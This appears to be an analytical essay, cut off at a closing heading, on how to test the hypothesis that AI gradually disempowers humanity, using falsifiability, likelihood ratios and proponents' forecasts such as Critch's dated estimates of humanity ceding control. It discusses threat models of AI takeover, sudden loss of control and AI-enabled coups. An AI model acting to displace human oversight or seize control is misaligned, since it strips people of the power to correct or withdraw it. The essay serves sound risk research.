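# What Evidence Would Count Against Gradual Disempowerment by AI

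## The hypothesis and what it takes to test it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesised loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned AI systems that escape control and seize power within a short time. In the gradual version, firms, ministries and media companies hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together they leave people with little say over what these institutions do.

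Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) give the standard statement of the hypothesis in *Position*, which first circulated in January 2025 and appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that gradual disempowerment could become effectively irreversible, and they class that outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Proof that disempowerment was permanent would come too late to be useful, so evidence for or against the hypothesis has to come from what firms, governments and citizens do between now and, say, the end of 2036.

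### The argument in six steps

A bank that lends to home buyers can illustrate the whole argument.

1. Large institutions today serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. The bank earns its money by lending to people who want homes, and most borrowers get roughly what they came for.
2. Two things keep institutions in line. People act on them deliberately, by voting, buying or complaining, and institutions need human work and cooperation to function at all. Borrowers can go to a competitor and voters can demand stricter lending rules. The bank also cannot run without loan officers, some of whom will balk at a policy they find indecent.
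3. When AI takes over the work, both supports weaken. The bank no longer employs officers who might balk. If its customers have lost their own jobs to AI, their savings and repayments make up less of its business, and their threat to leave costs it less.
4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively. If confusing fees pay, software that tries thousands of fee schedules will find more profitable confusion than a committee would.
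5. Damage in one domain spreads to the others. The bank's profits pay for lobbying and advertising, looser rules raise the profits again, and a government that collects its taxes from automated firms has less reason to listen to borrowers.
6. If this happens across enough institutions at once, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and in the end they may be unable to secure even their own survival.

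Kulveit and colleagues use the word alignment for the degree to which an institution's results match what people want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and buying. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for human work and cooperation. Implicit alignment matters most to the argument because it is easy to overlook and because it supports explicit alignment. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and that need helps make a lost election binding. If votes and purchases would still work after institutions had stopped needing people, the third step would fail, along with most of what follows. Retired people are a difficult case for the argument because they supply little labour, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large pensions and court their votes. A proponent can answer that pensioners live among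 workers who expect to retire, and that no country has yet had nearly everyone in the pensioners' position.

Disempowerment could also vary in severity. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from 90% to 30%. People then control more than three times as much wealth as before, but no longer control most of the economy. Rising living standards are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment, but almost no evidence against relative disempowerment. Anyone who cites them as a refutation, or dismisses them, has to specify which kind they mean.

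### Mechanism, trend and risk

Writers on the subject make three kinds of claim under the one name, and they need different tests.

A claim about mechanism describes how one thing causes another, for example that competition removes human oversight. A firm that pays people to check its AI's decisions has a cost that its rivals avoid, so it either drops the checks or loses business. Researchers can look for this now, on a small scale, by comparing markets with strong and weak competition. A claim about a trend is that human influence is falling. Testing this requires a measure of influence, repeated over years (Kulveit and colleagues suggest some), and a baseline, which is the trend expected without AI. A claim about risk is that there is a substantial chance of losing that influence permanently. No dataset records that chance, so people infer it from mechanisms, trends and a judgement about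 whether humanity could reverse course once it noticed.

Each of the three claims can hold without the others. Competition might remove oversight from advertising but not from courts or hospitals, in which case the mechanism would be real but the overall trend flat. Human influence might also fall for decades and then recover. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the problem is real but denies that it is an existential threat by itself. Another thinks human disempowerment is acceptable if a better and smarter system takes over. That is a disagreement about values, which measurement can't settle.

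Inferring a risk from a trend requires particular care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that social theorists habitually confuse trends with laws. A law has the form "if X happens, Y will happen", while a trend is a fact about some stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper therefore thought long-range prophecy about whole societies was impossible. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but societies are neither. On this view, the testable content of gradual disempowerment lies much more in its conditional claims, such as "if AI can do the checking more cheaply and the market is competitive, people will stop checking", than in its prediction of a long decline ending in permanent loss.

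Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and Jedlička reads all the feedback in their scenario as running one way, with each loss making the next more likely. The objection is that societies also push back. People organise, become alarmed, reinterpret what is happening to them and fight over it, and a scenario that omits this shows a population sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. One reply, contained in the six steps, is that people push back through votes, purchases and strikes, which are exactly what AI weakens. Jedlička argues from social theory and historical analogy and does not measure how strong the pushback would be, so the exchange leaves the matter open. It does suggest watching whether people regain control of an automated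 system when it harms them and they object.

### Why a failed prediction is not yet a refutation

Popper wanted people to agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how the contrast between general relativity and psychoanalysis shaped this view. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the sun would shift by a definite amount, different from the amount Newtonian mechanics implied. Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, and a result that didn't match Einstein's prediction would have refuted the theory. Psychoanalysts could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dives in to save one, because their theory ruled out no behavior.

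Critics have made the same complaint about arguments for AI catastrophe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory that superhuman AI would kill everyone is functionally unfalsifiable, because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment is less open to this complaint, since it is largely a theory about the earlier stages. But its adherents could still end up like the psychoanalysts, interpreting every outcome as support. They could say that a firm has lost oversight if it dismisses its human reviewers, and that the reviewers are rubber stamps if it keeps them. They could say that AI is replacing people if employment falls, and that the replacement has yet to begin if employment holds steady. Each of these readings may be correct in a given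 case, but someone who is ready to give all of them, whatever happens, is no longer making predictions.

A theory that nobody can test at present may still be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atoms, which were far too small to detect for most of the theory's history. Being untestable was a real weakness in atomism, but it would have been crude to class it with spiritualism for that reason.

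A failed prediction may not refute the risk claim, because the claim is probabilistic. Someone who puts the chance of permanent loss at 20 per cent is not shown to be wrong if the loss doesn't occur, just as a forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain is not shown to be wrong by a dry day. The philosopher Elliott Sober has asked whether a theory can be falsified at all if it does not strictly entail what we should observe. *Comment on Falsification* (2012) replies that it must be possible, or we could criticise only the most trivial scientific claims. But evidence cannot refute a probabilistic claim about a single, unrepeatable future. It can make the claim much less probable, and with enough of it most people will stop worrying.

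The other difficulty is that a hypothesis can't be tested alone, a point that goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. Getting a prediction from a hypothesis requires further assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else, and when the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two classic examples. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, worked out where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's mechanics.

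Suppose someone uses the gradual disempowerment hypothesis to predict that by 2032 insurers in competitive markets will have stopped paying people to review the claims that AI decides, but a survey that year finds that they still do. Perhaps competition does not remove oversight. But it may also be that AI was still making too many mistakes, that the law required a human signature, or that the survey counted people who never change a decision as reviewers.

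According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted such a rescue if the new side assumption led to new predictions that could fail, as the eighth planet did, and rejected it if the assumption merely protected the theory. "The law kept them there" meets this standard because it implies that reviewers will have disappeared from comparable markets without such a law, which can be checked. But "Human influence is draining away at some deeper level" can't be tested until its author specifies the level and a way of observing it.

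### Weighing an observation

If outright refutation is rare, the useful quantity is how far an observation should move us. The likelihood ratio gives it: the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a simple form when one writes beliefs as odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

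The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. The hypothesis is that a randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000 died during the year, and the evidence is that this person was 75 or older. About 57 per cent of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about ten. The evidence raises the probability of death from just under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. This is strong evidence, but death remains improbable because its initial probability was so low.

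If gradual disempowerment and a rival hypothesis start at even odds, an observation with a probability of 0.7 under gradual disempowerment and 0.6 under the rival has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17. It moves the odds to seven to six and the probability of gradual disempowerment from 50 to 54 per cent, a change hardly anyone would notice in their own thinking. A great deal of AI news is probably of this sort, such as reports that another profession has adopted the tools or another ministry has signed a contract. An observation with a probability of 0.1 under gradual disempowerment and 0.5 under the rival has a ratio of 0.2. Starting again from even odds, it lowers the odds to one to five and the probability from 50 to about 17 per cent. This second observation is disconfirming because it is clearly less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

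A test of this kind must be able to raise belief in the hypothesis as well as lower it. If the second observation does not occur, its absence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. The ratio is 1.8, and belief in the hypothesis should rise to about 64 per cent. A critic who proposes the test has to accept that increase, just as the psychoanalysts should have accepted evidence against their theories.

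Weak evidence can add up if the observations are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows that the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so ten observations with a ratio of 1.17 each would bring even odds to nearly five to one. But ten reports of firms adopting AI mostly reflect one fact, that AI has become cheap and good, so counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would lead to overconfidence.

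The same arithmetic applies indirectly to the risk claim. Suppose someone thinks the mechanism has a probability of one half, and that the chance of permanent loss is 30 per cent if the mechanism is real and 2 per cent if it is not. The overall risk is then 16 per cent. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers the mechanism's probability to one sixth and the overall risk to about 7 per cent, provided the observation changes the estimated risk only by changing the probability of the mechanism. These figures are invented, but in general, good evidence against a mechanism can halve a risk and still leave one that many people would think worth attention.

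The likelihoods for a hypothesis about the future of institutions are judgements, and proponents and critics will differ over them. In medicine, by contrast, a laboratory can measure how often a test comes back positive in sick and healthy people. Rough bounds are often enough, though. An observation is not worth arguing over if the two sides can agree only that its likelihood ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.3, but it is worth waiting for if they agree that the ratio lies between 0.1 and 0.4, whatever each side believed at the start.

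### The rivals

This arithmetic depends on what would be happening in the world if the gradual disempowerment hypothesis were false. The main rival hypothesis is benign automation, in which AI takes over tasks while people keep the power to direct, correct and withdraw it. Under both hypotheses, AI writes reports, handles claims and drafts regulations, some occupations shrink, and workers' share of income may well fall. The hypotheses are observationally equivalent with respect to these data, so collecting more of the same won't help tell them apart. They make different predictions about what happens when people want something other than what the system is delivering. Under benign automation, people can change the system or switch it off, and the change lasts, whereas under gradual disempowerment such attempts become steadily harder, less frequent and less successful.

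Another rival hypothesis is that human influence, or at least that of ordinary people, was already declining for other reasons before AI mattered. People who hold this view can point to the concentration of corporate ownership, the weakening of trade unions, or the growth of administrative bodies that few voters could name. This hypothesis is easy to forget when testing against benign automation, and leaving it out can make the evidence for gradual disempowerment look stronger than it is. Suppose that some sign of lost influence has a probability of 0.6 under gradual disempowerment, 0.2 under benign automation and 0.6 under the older decline. Someone who considers only the first two, at even odds, will raise gradual disempowerment from 50 to 75 per cent on seeing the sign. If they instead gave all three an equal chance, they would raise it from 33 to 43 per cent, and would raise the older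 decline by the same amount.

A related question is who ends up with the influence that ordinary people lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power in a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little argument that all humans would lose power so long as AI systems do what their owners want. For that to happen, extreme competition or extreme cultural drift would have to take control away from even the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies, and it is not obvious why it would. If this is right, evidence that citizens or employees have lost influence is as consistent with oligarchy as with the disempowerment of all humans, and only evidence about the people at the top could distinguish the two.

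The older decline is in one respect the easier rival explanation to test, because it began before AI came into wide use. If it is the whole explanation, measures of influence should have been falling before then and should keep falling at about the same rate. Gradual disempowerment implies that they fall faster afterwards, and faster still where AI has replaced more people. A data series that starts in 1990 might show the difference if the measure has stayed the same throughout, but one that starts in 2023 can't, because it doesn't include the earlier trend.

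## What proponents have and have not committed to

A hypothesis is easiest to test when its proponents have said in advance what they expect to see and what would surprise them. Neither the full paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues nor a long interview with one of those colleagues, the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, contains a falsifier, meaning an observation that the proponents agree would count against their hypothesis. Duvenaud recorded the two-and-a-half-hour interview in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised many objections but never asked Duvenaud what would change his mind, and Duvenaud didn't volunteer an answer. This finding covers only these two texts, and the proponents have written and spoken elsewhere too.

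Duvenaud came closest to naming evidence that would count against the thesis. He thinks governments treat people well because they need them, and he said he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government if people were still indispensable in some important roles. This implies that his concern would be weaker if AI got much better and institutions still couldn't do without people. But he did not specify the roles, or how long people would have to remain indispensable in them, and he expects the need to end. Later he said his estimate of the chance of disaster would fall substantially if someone discovered a way to give everyone an open-source AI that serves its user but cannot help with terrorism or destructive power grabs. Such a discovery would offer a remedy without showing that his account of the problem was wrong.

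### Eight statements

Proponents have nevertheless made many predictions, in the interview and elsewhere. On *Gradual Disempowerment*, a website that summarises their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make several about institutions under competitive pressure. Woodhouse quotes another from Douglas in *The Slow Way*, a newsletter article. The table sorts eight statements by whether they have a date, whether anyone could measure them, and whether anyone has named a result that would show them wrong.

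| Statement | Source | Date | Measurable? | Opposite result stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 70–80% chance that almost everything Duvenaud values will have been destroyed | Duvenaud, 80,000 Hours | By 2100 | No, it depends on Duvenaud's values | No |
| Even an incremental increase in AI capabilities poses a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues | None | No | No |
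| Decision-makers who resist pressure to reduce human involvement will lose their place to those who don't | Kulveit and colleagues | "Eventually" | Yes, by comparing organisations | No |
| If AI gets capable enough, nothing will be left that only people can do | Douglas, in Woodhouse | None | Hardly, since it is close to a definition of "capable enough" | No |
| Politicians will promise human oversight of AI, but governments won't put the promises into practice | Duvenaud, 80,000 Hours | None | Yes | No |
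| If 30–40% of people have large amounts of free time, a state that lets them protest as effectively as people can today will collapse | Duvenaud, 80,000 Hours | None | Yes | No |
| At least once a month, someone will try to launch an AI that earns its own money | Duvenaud, 80,000 Hours | Every month "for the foreseeable future" | Yes | No, but a month without an attempt would be one |
| Competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare | A conference talk that Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours | None | Yes | Yes, by a critic |

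The prediction about AI systems that earn their own money is the most precise of the eight, but it is among the least useful because people could try to create such systems every month even if automation were benign.

The statement about protest is more useful because it includes a number. Duvenaud reasons that states can tolerate road blockades and similar disruption while most people have jobs to go to, but not once a third of the population could do this all day. Evidence against this could come from a country that kept its rights of protest and remained stable for several years after 30 per cent of adults had lost their work to AI. That figure would have to exclude people who are retired, studying or caring for relatives, since many adults already do no paid work and states have not collapsed. A government that passed a strict requirement for human oversight, and enforced it while its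 competitors automated, would be a counterexample to the statement about politicians.

The commitment in the last row prompted a rebuttal. Duvenaud helped organise a conference on whether any stable and desirable social order could follow human-level AI, and one speaker argued that competition between states constrains their welfare spending. Another researcher applied to attend with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers settle into a stable arrangement and still spend a great deal on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that someone had taken a position clear enough for someone else to rebut. The model shows only that such an arrangement is possible, not that real states would reach it. But it identifies a condition, the number of rival powers, on which the two sides have different expectations.

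Some later public statements have been less specific. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (October 2026) reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and that one of them calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". These statements convey how much is at stake but include no claim that a reader could check in 2036.

### What the estimate of 70 to 80 per cent depends on

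Duvenaud's estimate for 2100 covers sudden catastrophes as well as slow ones, so it may not be the firmest commitment in the table, even though it has both a date and a probability. He told 80,000 Hours that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment gets partway and then people lose control quickly, through a failure of alignment or some faster takeover. A coup with AI-controlled weapons in 2034 would fit this forecast without showing that the slow process is dangerous by itself.

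Much of the estimate also depends on values. Wiblin asked how far it would fall for someone who welcomed a future full of intelligent beings doing things Duvenaud doesn't find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would be only 5 or 10 per cent. Both figures are based on the same expected course of events, so no observation could resolve the difference between them.

Observations could bear on the underlying factual assumption that competition will prevail over coordination at the highest level. Duvenaud leans this way because empires have repeatedly tried to fix their values for good and have always failed. Wiblin has the opposite intuition, that one group will take over or the main powers will negotiate a division of resources. Duvenaud called the question "wide open in my mind" and advised people not to take his answer very seriously. He also said that a central claim of the paper is that AI will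 both intensify harmful competition and help people foresee trouble and coordinate, and that it isn't clear which effect will win. Nothing that happens could contradict a claim that the outcome is unclear. But if rival governments agreed to limit their use of AI, each giving up real advantages, and kept the agreement for years, a probability as high as 70 per cent would be harder to defend.

### The metrics in section 6.2

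Section 6.2 of the full "Gradual Disempowerment" paper comes closest to a plan for testing. For the economy, it proposes tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI systems, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Its cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. For politics, it suggests tracking the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, and how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

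"Gradual Disempowerment" sets no thresholds for these metrics, such as how high an AI share of corporate decisions would be worrying, or what reading in what year would be reassuring. It also acknowledges that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for measuring alignment. To judge whether an economy gives people what they want, a researcher needs a measure of their wants that is independent of the economy. But advertising, schooling and the news have already shaped the wants that people express through purchases, votes and survey answers. If AI changes those wants, people may report satisfaction with a system that they would have rejected earlier.

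Most of the proposed metrics would measure how far AI has spread, not how much influence people have lost. Both gradual disempowerment and benign automation predict that AI will make more decisions and more films, so a rise in either would do little to show which is happening. The AI share of GDP is zero today because AI systems can't own property, so any income they generate belongs to a person or an organisation. Unless the law changed, the share would stay at zero even if AI did all the work. If statisticians instead counted the income that AI earns for its owners, the share would rise under benign automation too.

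An episode from August 2025 shows how easily the cultural metrics could mislead. Wiblin asked for the best examples of cultural disempowerment so far, and Duvenaud chose OpenAI's attempt to retire its model GPT-4o. Many users had formed intense relationships with the model, and their outcry was so great that OpenAI kept it available. On a metric of human relationships with AI, this is a warning sign. But customers also objected to a company's decision and got it reversed, which is what we would expect if automation were benign. Duvenaud soon agreed that the episode wasn't disempowerment in itself, since people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He worries about a self-reinforcing loss, in which people make fewer decisions and their wishes therefore have less effect on which future models attract investment and survive.

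The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the most promising item on the list because the two hypotheses predict different results for it. Combining it with another item would produce a real commitment. Proponents could have committed, for instance, to lowering their estimate of the risk if AI came to draft most legislation in some country and elections there still changed policy as much as before. Anyone could then have argued about the wording, collected the data and held them to it.

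### Small steps and unrecognised harms

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment needs no sudden or transformative advance in AI, and that "even an incremental increase in AI capabilities" is dangerous. They also expect people to lose influence mainly because machines outcompete them in almost all of society's functions. These claims are compatible, since many small improvements could eventually add up to such machines, but together they make it harder to establish what evidence proponents would count against their view. An adherent can say that small steps were enough if people lose influence while AI is still limited, or that AI isn't yet competitive in enough functions if people keep their influence.

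Before stable human influence could count as evidence against gradual disempowerment, proponents would have to specify how much human work AI must replace before each effect should appear. Suppose they expected human influence over lending decisions to weaken once AI handles 80 per cent of loan applications. Stable influence at 95 per cent would then count against their view, but at 30 per cent it would not be evidence either way. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher with closely related worries, has at least published a dated forecast.

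The second passage is a warning that disempowerment may cause kinds of harm that people can't easily recognise in advance. This may well be true, since people who lose a skill or a habit of deliberation over twenty years might not notice the loss. But if nobody can recognise the harm, failing to find any is no longer evidence that none exists. Duvenaud made the same point to 80,000 Hours with a comparison to a turkey on a farm. The farmer feeds it every day, which looks like evidence that the farmer is on its side, but a farmer fattening it up to eat would feed it too. Duvenaud expects the early phase to look good for the average person, so a decade of cheap services and rising comfort would not reassure him.

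He is right that the daily feeding has a likelihood ratio of about one, but the turkey could look for better evidence by finding out what happened to last year's turkeys or pushing at the gate to see whether it opens. For people, pushing at the gate means trying to change or withdraw an AI system they depend on. The result is informative even while the system is serving them well, and even if nobody has thought of the eventual harm.

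### Asking for measurement before the data exist

The best reply on the proponents' behalf is that an argument about risk, unlike a finished theory, is meant to get people to start measuring before the data exist, because data that could settle the matter might arrive too late to be useful. Duvenaud presents the work this way. He calls claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague, says that making them measurable is some of the most basic work still to be done, and describes himself as an amateur who hopes to provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing better.

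This is a good answer to the complaint that a paper from January 2025 had no thresholds, since nobody could have set them sensibly without a few years of data. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the paper named no result that would count against its thesis, because saying which way a measure should move requires no data. It also gets weaker with time, because proponents who ask for measurement should eventually say what they have learned from it.

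In the interview, Duvenaud described a Gradual Disempowerment Index that his coauthors Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Jan Kulveit were developing with others. Experts and experienced forecasters would give probabilities on concrete questions, so critics could disagree without writing a paper or appearing on a podcast. Duvenaud acknowledged problems with possible indicators. He had suggested rates of sexually transmitted disease, since a sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into isolated lives with machines. But it might also mean that public health had improved or that people had found relationships they liked better. Another candidate was whether people receive more than 10 per cent of GDP. He feared that groups competing for welfare payments would corrupt this measure by fighting over who counts as human, and that hybrids of people and AI might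 win that fight.

In October 2026, the paper's website had menu entries for the paper's sections and its two published versions, but none for an index. That is weak evidence that the index was unfinished, because Metaculus would be a more natural place to publish it. A volunteer project's dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, was online in May 2026. Its stated aim is to gather metrics that indicate AI's influence over important functions of society, along with related news. This approach has the same weakness as the paper's own list. AI's influence in a hospital can grow because doctors have lost control of it, or because they find it useful and can stop using it whenever they like, and the dashboard would show an increase in both cases.

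Duvenaud's other project could produce firmer commitments. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others, he is training language models only on text written before a cut-off date such as 1930. The researchers can then measure the probability such a model assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, and adjust their forecasting method until it predicts past events well. The same method, applied to a model with data up to 2025, would yield forecasts for 2035. The main technical problem is that later text keeps getting into the training data. A subtler problem is that people tend to ask about events that happened, so the question itself can reveal the outcome. Duvenaud's example is a visitor from the future who asks whether he is worried about Lithuania invading Canada, which would give him a reason to worry. Forecasts from a method with a good historical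 record would still be more useful than a personal estimate for 2100, since people could compare them with events by the end of 2036.

### Who would lose influence

Even a well-designed index would have to specify whose influence it measures. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has also studied how small groups could use AI to stage a coup, objects that the argument shows power concentrating in a few people rather than everyone losing it. He makes a related point about culture, which Wiblin put to Duvenaud. On this view, if people still have most of the money, they will still be the main customers for books, films and music, so AI will have to cater to their tastes even if it creates everything they watch and read.

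Duvenaud largely accepted this for as long as people keep their wealth and property rights. He fears that the market for human tastes will become a small niche beside a much larger and faster exchange of culture between machines, and that it will survive only while nothing powerful wants to displace it. On that account, cultural disempowerment depends heavily on economic disempowerment. The share of content that AI creates, one of the paper's cultural metrics, is then a poor guide. It would be more informative to know who pays for the content and whether creators still lose money when people dislike it.

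In response to the broader objection, Duvenaud told Wiblin that what matters is whether institutions have reasons to serve their citizens, and that the paper isn't really about human versus AI control. He said he would be very frightened of a human dictator who didn't need human subjects. If the hypothesis is that institutions will lose their reasons to serve citizens, an oligarchy that owned all the AI and ignored everyone else would confirm it. But in the conference version, Kulveit and colleagues describe a weakening of human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states, and they present this in the title as an existential risk to humanity. If the claim is that humanity as a whole loses control of its future, the same oligarchy is a rival outcome, because some people would still be in charge and could in principle change course.

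The choice between these readings determines what counts as evidence. On Duvenaud's reading, the relevant data are whether ordinary people's votes change policy, whether their complaints get decisions reversed, and whether employers still need them. A fall in these measures would support the hypothesis no matter who gained. If the claim is about humanity as a whole, researchers have to look at the most powerful people instead.

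Duvenaud gives examples of powerful people losing control. English kings once held absolute power but became figureheads as important decisions moved to Parliament and the press. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. These cases show that owning nearly everything doesn't guarantee keeping control. But in both, power passed to other people, so they don't show that humans as a whole could lose it. Duvenaud's modern example is the heads of the leading AI companies, who believed that AI could be an existential risk and responded by starting rival companies. That is evidence that powerful people fail to coordinate, though each of them still controls a company.

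A sharper test would be to look for owners who try to reverse course. Suppose the controlling owner of a large company orders it to stop using AI for some major function. As invented figures, say competition has a 60 per cent chance of undoing the order within two years if even the powerful are losing control, and a 20 per cent chance if they are gaining it at everyone else's expense. Someone who began at even odds would then put the probability of a general loss of control at 75 per cent if the order were undone, and 33 per cent if it stood. Real cases would be difficult to interpret. An owner who brings the AI back because profits have fallen may simply prefer the money, in which case they are still getting what they want. Stronger evidence would come from owners who were willing to bear the loss but failed anyway, because the other shareholders forced them out or a competitor took the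 whole market.

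## Predictions tied to dates and predictions tied to AI ability

A calendar-indexed prediction is tied to a date, such as the end of 2036, while a capability-indexed prediction is tied to AI reaching a certain level of ability, whenever that happens. Most of the proponents' statements have neither a date nor a defined level of ability. Two published forecasts come closer. In 2024, Andrew Critch put dates on a gradual loss of control. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked a panel what would follow from slow and from rapid AI progress.

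### Critch's dates

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates that once companies have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, there is a 35 per cent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first such systems and dies out. He gives an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity survives that stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival.

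Critch expects gradual disempowerment to happen through industry. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and utilities are enough to build and maintain machines. Once firms have automated all of them, an economy could run without human workers or customers, while health care, farming and education decline. People would die from pollution, resource depletion or war. Most people would object to the process, but Critch thinks that between 1 and 10 per cent would tolerate it and gain power from it until they too were replaced.

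Critch places 80 per cent of the 50 per cent between 2030 and 2040, the years in which people would cede control. He expects the last deaths between 2040 and 2050, and he told a commenter that extinction could become inevitable well before it was complete. A populous and comfortable world in 2040 would therefore not be evidence against this part of his forecast. Evidence against it would have to show that people could still change the course of the economy, which is much harder to establish than that they are alive.

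Critch gave the gradual outcome a probability of 50 per cent, with 40 of those 50 percentage points in the 2030s. If observers could establish that nobody had ceded control by 2040, those 40 points would be ruled out and ten would remain, assuming that none of the ten lay before 2030. Critch gave the other 50 points to everything else, so the probability of the gradual outcome would fall to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.2.

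The result for the end of 2036 depends on how the 40 points are spread over the decade, which Critch does not specify. If they are spread evenly, at four points a year from the start of 2030, seven uneventful years remove 28 points and leave 22 ÷ 72, or about 31 per cent. If the yearly chance climbs steadily from zero, those years remove only about 20 points and leave 38 per cent. If it starts high and declines steadily to zero, those years leave 21 per cent.

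This arithmetic treats all other outcomes as equally compatible with uneventful years, which is wrong on Critch's own numbers. Of the other 50 points, he gives 35 to a sudden loss of control, 28 of them before 2030. If that has not happened by 2030, most of its probability is ruled out too, and the gradual outcome becomes a larger share of what is left. The table assumes an even spread over the 2030s. Its ranges reflect the remaining seven points for sudden loss of control, which have no dates beyond 2030.

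| Time, if neither disaster has begun | Gradual outcome, taken alone | Gradual outcome, all three together | Survival, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's starting point, 2024 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| End of 2036 | 31% | 50–59% | 34–41% |
| Start of 2040 | 17% | 31–40% | 47–60% |

Someone who accepted all of Critch's numbers would be at least as worried about the gradual outcome at the end of 2036 as in 2024, even though their estimate of survival had more than doubled. The uneventful years still count against the gradual outcome relative to survival, with a likelihood ratio of 0.44. But that is not enough to reverse Critch's starting odds of ten to three in favour of the gradual outcome. With the same ratio, a critic who started at one to ten would end up at about one to twenty-three.

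Critch also hoped to be wrong, and he asked readers to treat the forecast as conditional and to change the outcome if they could. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) likewise presents its scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Critch thought the main safeguard against the gradual version would be worldwide coordination to protect the industries that serve people. If governments agreed on this in 2031 and people were still in control in 2040, the agreement might be the reason, so the outcome would be weak evidence about the effects of unrestrained competition. If people kept control without any such agreement, that would cast doubt on the mechanism.

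### Why dates fail

AGI could also arrive later than Critch expected. In 2024 he gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before the end of 2029, and he based his dates for the loss of control on that estimate. If AGI arrived in 2042, his forecast for the 2030s would be wrong, but its failure would not show how institutions behave once they can operate without people.

Forecasts of AI ability have moved a long way in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, had moved their median estimates later, towards 2030. In November 2026 several of the same people moved them earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary to arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate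 slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how much faster Anthropic was now making progress. Anyone who had derived a date for disempowerment from the group's forecasts would have had to change it, even though METR's estimate has no bearing on whether voters or customers will keep their influence.

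A prediction tied to a date can also come true for reasons other than AI. If citizens had less influence in 2036 than in 2026, the cause might be a war, an economic crisis or the decline in influence that was already under way. But a date is useful because nobody can postpone it. One existing forecasting question, on administrative disempowerment before 2030, has this advantage.

### What the expert panel forecast

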